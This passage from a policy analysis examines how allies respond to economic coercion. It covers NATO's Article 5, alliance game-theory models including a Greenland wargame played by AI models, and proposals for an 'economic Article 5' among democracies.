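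In the 2025 cases, a deal between the United States and China brought relief within weeks, but allies had no part in writing it. The deal then gave Washington a reason not to reopen the quarrel on Japan's behalf. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay, as summarised by the news site Minval, Washington offered Tokyo only symbolic support to avoid upsetting relations with China. In September 2026 the United States extended its truce with Beijing while an ally was still under pressure, in contrast to Campbell's promise to Australia.

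That leaves only a few results that joint action helped produce: the end of the rare-earth quotas, Lithuania's ability to hold out and possibly the Greenland retreat. Allies may also have limited how far a coercer would go. The Straits Times describes China's curbs on Japan, which are milder than a complete ban, as calculated to hurt without provoking a reaction from Washington. If so, the alliance has protected Japan from something worse, but nobody can know what Beijing would otherwise have done.

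Comparative studies do not establish which responses work. The OECD credits collective attention at the G7 with helping targeted countries and discouraging further coercion, but its trade-flow data cannot test that claim. Council on Geostrategy's *The People's Republic of China's economic coercion in the Indo-Pacific* attributes the resilience of Australia, Japan and Taiwan to new markets, closer partnerships and a refusal to escalate, but does not separate their effects. Chatham House's *Safeguarding the UK against economic coercion* (2026) looks for lessons for Britain in the strategies of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea. Such comparisons all miss cases in which a government gave in to a threat before it was carried out, so they probably make resistance look more common than it is.

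Quah (2026), in *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*, examines American pressure, which most of this research neglects, and identifies four ways other countries respond. A country can acquiesce, adapt by building its own capacity, aggregate by joining with others, or resist. South Korea both resisted and aggregated in 2022, when the United States passed subsidies for electric cars assembled in North America. It objected directly to Washington while seeking a common position with Japan and the EU. In Quah's account, acquiescence and resistance work immediately, while adaptation and aggregation take longer to work, so a country may give way now to gain time to build something with others.

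Quah also reports that great powers do adjust to these strategies. If that is right, joint action is more useful than the results of single disputes suggest. But the database covers responses to all kinds of American policy, including subsidies, not only coercion. Quah used an AI system to search and code government documents and news, checking samples by hand over 14 rounds of revision. This makes a large dataset practical to build, but another researcher would need to code the same cases independently before anyone relied on the pattern.

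## Why does no existing commitment trigger a response automatically?

In all seven past cases, governments decided whether and how to help only after the pressure had started. An automatic response would remove that delay because it takes effect once a condition is met, with no further political decision. No agreement on economic coercion contains one. Even under NATO's promise of collective defence, the usual model for an "economic Article 5", each ally chooses what it will do.

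### What Article 5 obliges allies to do

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so a member could meet this duty by sending a tank division or field hospitals. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, so parliaments keep their powers over war and spending.

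The drafters left this room for discretion on purpose, because leading US senators refused any text that might take the country to war without a decision by Congress. European negotiators had wanted a promise from the United States similarly firm to the one in the Brussels Treaty of 1948, in which Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg promised one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power".

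NATO has invoked Article 5 once, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then only on condition that the attacks had come from abroad. The allies confirmed the decision on 2 October, after American officials had shown them evidence. Two days later they agreed on eight measures, which included sharing more intelligence and sending radar aircraft to patrol American skies. Even after such a visible attack, the allies took three weeks to confirm that it had come from abroad and then still had to negotiate their response.

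America's Pacific allies have promised one another even less. Separate treaties tie each of them to Washington, but no region-wide duty obliges Japan to defend the Philippines or Australia to defend Japan, according to The Philippine Star's *A Rim for the Pacific* (2026), so each would have to decide at the time whether to help.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to come when needed. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a quarrel over interests it does not share. A firmer promise reduces the fear of abandonment but increases the fear of entrapment. The Philippine Star describes both fears in the Pacific, where Washington has kept some commitments vague to avoid being pulled into a conflict, and allies afraid of being left alone have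 hedged.

Both fears apply to technology. A Portuguese minister might worry that nobody will help when the hospitals' software stops, and a Finnish minister might worry that Finland will lose its own cloud services because of a Portuguese tax.

The main argument for accepting entrapment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. A supplier state can hope to divide nine governments that will meet before responding, but if it knows they will respond even if they would then prefer not to, it has to decide whether a cut-off is worth that response.

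James Fearon, a political scientist, later distinguished two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands, so that backing down would do them serious harm, or sink costs, by spending money beforehand that they would spend only if they were serious. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they run a greater risk of war. A promise of automatic sanctions is a way of tying hands, whereas building a reserve of computing capacity sinks costs and, unlike the promise, is still useful if the supplier state goes ahead with the cutoff.

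### How good are the reasons against automatic responses?

An automatic rule needs a condition that someone can check quickly. Allies can quickly check whether a service has been lost, but whether the loss is coercion depends on motive and sometimes on whether a government was the target. *How to Stop Chinese Coercion* (Cha 2022) opens with the National Basketball Association, the American league that Beijing punished in October 2019 after a team manager posted support for protesters in Hong Kong. The league is a private business, so a treaty body would have had to decide whether taking its games off Chinese television was pressure on the United States. Such disputes are a strong reason not to automate pressure, but a weak reason not to automate help, since the loss of a service could trigger it.

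National law is also an obstacle, though one that governments can largely remove beforehand. Export licences and budgets rest on national statutes, and a minister cannot sign away a parliament's powers. Quah notes that Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to match the chip restrictions that the United States had announced the previous October. The Japanese rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, almost a year after the American ones.

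Central banks have shown how emergency help can be arranged in advance. In the 2008 financial crisis the US Federal Reserve opened swap lines, through which other central banks could borrow dollars against their own currencies. In 2013 six central banks made their swap lines permanent, so they no longer have to negotiate them in a crisis. Central banks can do this because they are independent and hold the borrower's currency as security. A parliament could still vote money for an emergency fund in advance, or authorise a minister to suspend certain licences if a defined condition is met.

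The same promise can also cost members different amounts. If a group automatically stopped servicing chipmaking machines, the Netherlands would bear most of the loss and Portugal almost none. The group could instead set the size of each member's contribution and let the member choose its form. A contribution of 0.01% of GDP, for example, would cost a country with a $1 trillion economy $100 million, which it could provide as computing time, cash or lost exports. This would share the burden fairly but could produce a weak response, since no member would volunteer the most painful export ban.

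Another worry is that guaranteed help would make governments careless. They might pick quarrels they would otherwise avoid, or put off finding a second supplier. The evidence on military alliances is fairly reassuring. In a 2015 study of American military disputes from 1948 to 2010, the political scientist Michael Beckley found only five in which alliances had arguably drawn the United States in. But he attributes this partly to loopholes in American promises, so we can infer little from it about promises without loopholes. Australia and Lithuania both provoked China without any guarantee of help, which suggests that governments often take such risks for domestic reasons. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rules guard against carelessness by leaving each member to bear the first part of any loss, up to 7% of its normal consumption.

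An automatic rule would also leave governments less room to bargain. If they publish the trigger, the supplier state can stay just below it. A rule that applied after 30 days would not have covered the June order, which lasted 18 days. Negotiators also need to be able to lift measures in exchange for concessions, so any automatic rule has to let members suspend a measure by vote. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, because the supplier state would have to offer something to obtain the vote.

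The hardest objection to an automatic response to answer is the risk of retaliation. Each member would have to provoke a supplier it depends on, at a time the supplier state had chosen. If a finance ministry runs its payroll on an American cloud, its government will hesitate to join sanctions against the United States, even if it has signed a commitment to do so. That fear will shrink only as members build fallback systems, which is a good reason for them to organise help for each other before they organise sanctions.

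Governments were still avoiding binding promises in autumn 2026, even on a problem that many of them share. In October, 14 economies signed a non-binding, US-led statement against industrial overcapacity, the production of far more cars, batteries or solar panels than markets can absorb. They agreed to set up platforms to examine five sectors and to hold technical discussions on possible joint measures, according to Okun's *Trump needs partners when it comes to China’s overcapacity*. At least five of the signatories, including the EU and Japan, were under American investigation for overcapacity.

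### A model with six allies

Suppose a state is coercing one of six allies and will yield if at least four of the six impose a joint measure. Each member that joins pays a cost *c*. If the coercer yields, every member gains a larger benefit *b*, including those that did nothing, because all of them are safer. Say that *b* is €500 million and *c* is €200 million. Whether a member should join depends on how many of the other five do.

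| Others that join | Result if the member joins | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Loses €200 million, and the coercer does not yield | Nothing |
| Exactly 3 | Gains €300 million | Nothing |
| 4 or 5 | Gains €300 million | Gains €500 million |

If nobody joins, the situation is stable, because any member that acted alone would pay €200 million for no result. It is also stable if exactly four join. If one of the four left, it would save €200 million but lose €500 million, and if one of the other two joined, it would pay €200 million for a result it was already getting. No other number is stable, because any member could leave and save €200 million without changing the outcome. One, two or three members are too few to get the result, and five or six are more than are needed.

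All six states want the coercer to yield and would gain from the joint measure, but they may all still fail to act because each expects the others to do nothing.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose a member doesn't know whether the other five will join, and thinks each will do so independently with the same probability. Joining makes a difference only if exactly three of the others join. The chance of that is highest when each is 60% likely to join, and even then it is only about 35%. Joining is therefore worth at most about €173 million to the member on average, less than the €200 million it costs, so the member should stay out however likely it thinks its allies are to join.

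If the members meet, each can learn what the others will do instead of guessing. If three members say they will act and the others believe them, a fourth gains €300 million by joining. Better still, each member can promise to act only if at least three others do. This carries almost no risk, because no member has to act unless enough others make the same promise. No court has to enforce the result, since none of the four gains by leaving.

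But the six could form 15 different groups of four, and each state would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. A member might use Schelling's tactic against its own allies by announcing early that its parliament will never agree. The supplier state can also break up the group by offering one member a private exemption. Any exemption worth more than €300 million would tempt one of the four to leave, and the other three would then fail. A written duty not to accept new terms during the first days protects the group when it is most fragile.

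If all six had promised an automatic response, they would no longer get stuck with no one responding. The coercer might not act at all, and then nobody would pay anything. If it did act, any member that trusted the other five to respond could save €200 million by breaking its promise. The group would tend to shrink from six to four, which would still be enough. But if the members had misjudged the coercer and it yielded only to five, those two departures would make the measure fail. Real governments never know the exact number needed, and it depends on who joins as well as how many.

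### The Greenland simulation

Adl and Williams (2026) present a richer version of this model in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, which examines American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. They ask why alliances deter outsiders better than they restrain their own members. Part of their answer is that the strongest member usually enforces the rules, so when it breaks them, the others lose their main enforcer.

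In their model, a member that resists the coercion alongside *n* others receives

δB − K/(*n* + 1) + βΔx

which is the value it places on upholding the rule, minus its share of the cost K, plus a reward for helping a partner. A member that stays out receives

αW − γ(*n*/N)P

which is the advantage of keeping quiet, minus a shame that grows with the share of the alliance's N members that resist. As more members resist, resisting becomes cheaper and staying out more embarrassing. The alliance therefore has a tipping point, which Adl and Williams call *n\**. Below it, members drop out until nobody resists, and above it everyone joins.

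Every member joins, rather than just enough of them, because the model assumes that a member that stays out gets none of the value of the restored rule. That assumption is questionable because the rule would protect that member too. If the member did get that value, as in the six-state example, only shame and loyalty would discourage it from leaving the work to others.

Their simplified formula for the tipping point is also unreliable. In an alliance of six where δB is 2, K is 6, βΔx is 0.5, αW is 1.4 and γP is 1, the full equations show that a member should resist once three others do. The simplified formula puts the tipping point at about seven others, more than the alliance contains.

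In the model, a state can help by going first. Denmark committed 42 billion kroner, roughly $6 billion, to Arctic defence in 2025. Adl and Williams interpret this as a way to lower the tipping point, because the other allies could see that one member was already paying. A state that pays for part of a shared computing reserve before its partners agree to contribute would be doing something similar.

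Eight advanced AI models then played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 five-round games to test these ideas. All eight escalated more when their instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games.

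These results are weak evidence of how allied governments would behave. A single player represented NATO, so the games could not test the theory's main point, which is how many members have to act before the rest follow. The AI models may also have responded to names such as "Russia" based on associations from their training texts, without working out the payoffs. Adl and Williams could not afford to run all the games they had planned.

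### Two proposals for an economic Article 5

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has made the most detailed recent proposal. In *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* (Alliance of Democracies, 2026), he calls for a "Democracies-7" made up of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which together produce about $36 trillion a year, around 30% of the world's output. The group would be open to the United States but would work without it, so the group could respond to American as well as Chinese coercion.

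A member under pressure would bring its case to the group's council. If four of the seven members agreed that it faced economic coercion, four kinds of measure could follow:

- emergency supplies to replace what the coercer withheld
- open markets for the exports it blocked
- joint restrictions on imports from it
- sanctions on organisations that took part in the coercion

In Rasmussen's example, if China boycotted New Zealand, the other members would buy the blocked goods and warn Beijing that further pressure would bring restrictions from all seven economies. In the past, allies have seldom put any pressure on the coercer.

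But the response would not be automatic. The council would have to vote on whether there was coercion, which raises the same problems of proof and delay as the EU's procedure. Members would also not have to take part in every action. Rasmussen calls four votes out of seven a super-majority, but it is the smallest majority possible. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea could pass a decision although they produce only about a sixth of the group's output, and their measures might not impress China or the United States. The EU, which produces more than half of the group's output, would have to agree internally before it could vote. Rasmussen therefore wants the EU to decide by qualified majority and let willing member states go ahead when it cannot agree.

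Still, the group would have one way to discourage shirking. Membership would last two years at a time, and renewal would depend partly on a member's willingness to act. In the six-state model, this would work if a member valued its seat at more than the €200 million it saved by staying out of the response.

An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026 called for a formal economic security alliance that would include the United States. According to Minval, members would treat economic pressure on one as a challenge to all and respond together. Later they could align tariffs, investment rules and export controls, as NATO grew from a promise into an integrated military organisation. The G7's coordination platform failed, according to the essay, because it had no binding mechanisms.

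The case for such an alliance rests on its size. The United States, Europe and Japan together produce about three times as much as China. The essay cites an estimate by the political scientists Stephen Brooks and Ben Vagle that, in a complete economic break with America and its allies, China would lose 5 to 11 times as large a share of its GDP in the short run as the United States would. A threat on that scale could well deter Beijing. But the estimate compares China only with the United States, and a European country that bought most of its magnets from China could lose a far larger share of its GDP than the United States would.

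The essay also acknowledges that allies have little trust in Washington. Even under President Biden, they avoided large joint commitments because the next president might abandon them. The essay therefore calls for the United States to lift its tariffs on allies first and to limit by law any president's power to reimpose them. That condition is hard to meet, since Congress did almost nothing when the tariffs began in 2025, and the administration found other legal grounds for tariffs after the Supreme Court struck them down.

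A pledge to treat pressure on one member as a challenge to all would require a response even if the United States cut a member off, but the allies would then have lost their strongest member and would face it as an opponent, as in Adl and Williams's account of Greenland. Rasmussen's group is better suited to an American cut-off, while the *Foreign Affairs* alliance would be more powerful against China.

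### Designs between a vote and an automatic response

Allies could automate parts of a response without giving up control of the rest.

| Design | What happens without a joint vote | What members still decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help by default, pressure by vote | Members lend capacity, parts and engineers once a loss is confirmed | Any measure against the supplier state | The supplier state pays little for the cut-off |
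| Measures that stand unless stopped | A prepared measure starts on a fixed date | Whether to stop or suspend it | Reluctant members may not apply it |
| Opt-outs with compensation | Every member takes part or pays | Whether to opt out | Too many may opt out |
| Pre-authorised licences | Exports to allies go ahead at once | Whether to suspend exports to the coercer | Licences cover only what national law allows |

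Allies can agree most easily on help that starts by default. Eurasia Review's *Why America Needs A New Israel In Taiwan And A New NATO* illustrates why with Taiwanese farmers. When China barred Taiwan's pineapples in 2021, Japan already admitted them and growers knew its inspection rules, so Taiwan could raise its export target for Japan from 3,500 to 5,000 tonnes. In June 2022 China closed its market to Taiwanese grouper, after buying 91% of the exports the year before. The farmers still had to feed the fish and could not wait for allies to agree on what Beijing intended. The essay proposes that partners settle health certificates and trial shipments in advance, so that producers can reach another market quickly.

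The equivalent for a lost AI service would be tests, security clearances and contracts that members complete before anyone is cut off. Rasmussen's plan could also work this way: the group could start replacement supplies and open its markets as soon as a member confirmed its loss, and vote only on restrictions and sanctions.

Under the second design, a measure takes effect unless members stop it. The United Nations adopted such a rule after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any remaining party filed a complaint, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany filed one in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they refused to accept it as valid, and the rule provided no way to make them comply.

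In the six-state model, if four objections were needed to stop a measure, it would go ahead with only three willing members. If the other three then didn't apply it, the measure would fail and the willing members would still pay €200 million each. Three objections should therefore be enough to stop a measure. More generally, the group should start one only when the members that haven't objected are numerous and large enough to make it work.

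Opt-outs with compensation let members stay out of a joint response if they pay instead. In a similar arrangement, when the EU began to finance weapons for Ukraine in 2022, Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained and put their share towards non-lethal supplies. In the model, two members that opted out could each pay €133 million, which would give the four that acted €67 million apiece. All six would then bear the same cost and end up €367 million better off, and the supplier state would have to offer more to lure one of the four away. The two would still prefer to keep their money, so the group should collect deposits in advance. Compensation also cannot replace a unique contribution, so a measure that depends on Dutch machines would end if the Netherlands opted out.

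Governments already approve some exports to close partners in advance. A general EU authorisation lets companies send most dual-use goods to Japan, Canada, Britain and a few other countries without applying for each shipment. Allies could extend such permissions to the spare parts and technical help that a cut-off member would need, but not to chips whose re-export still requires American permission.

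Governments could use the same method to prepare pressure in advance. For example, the Dutch trade ministry could add a clause to each licence for servicing chipmaking machines abroad, allowing it to suspend the work if the customer's government cuts off an ally. The minister would still have to decide, but could do so in an afternoon. But customers would also read the clause, and some would train their own engineers or look for another supplier long before anyone used it.
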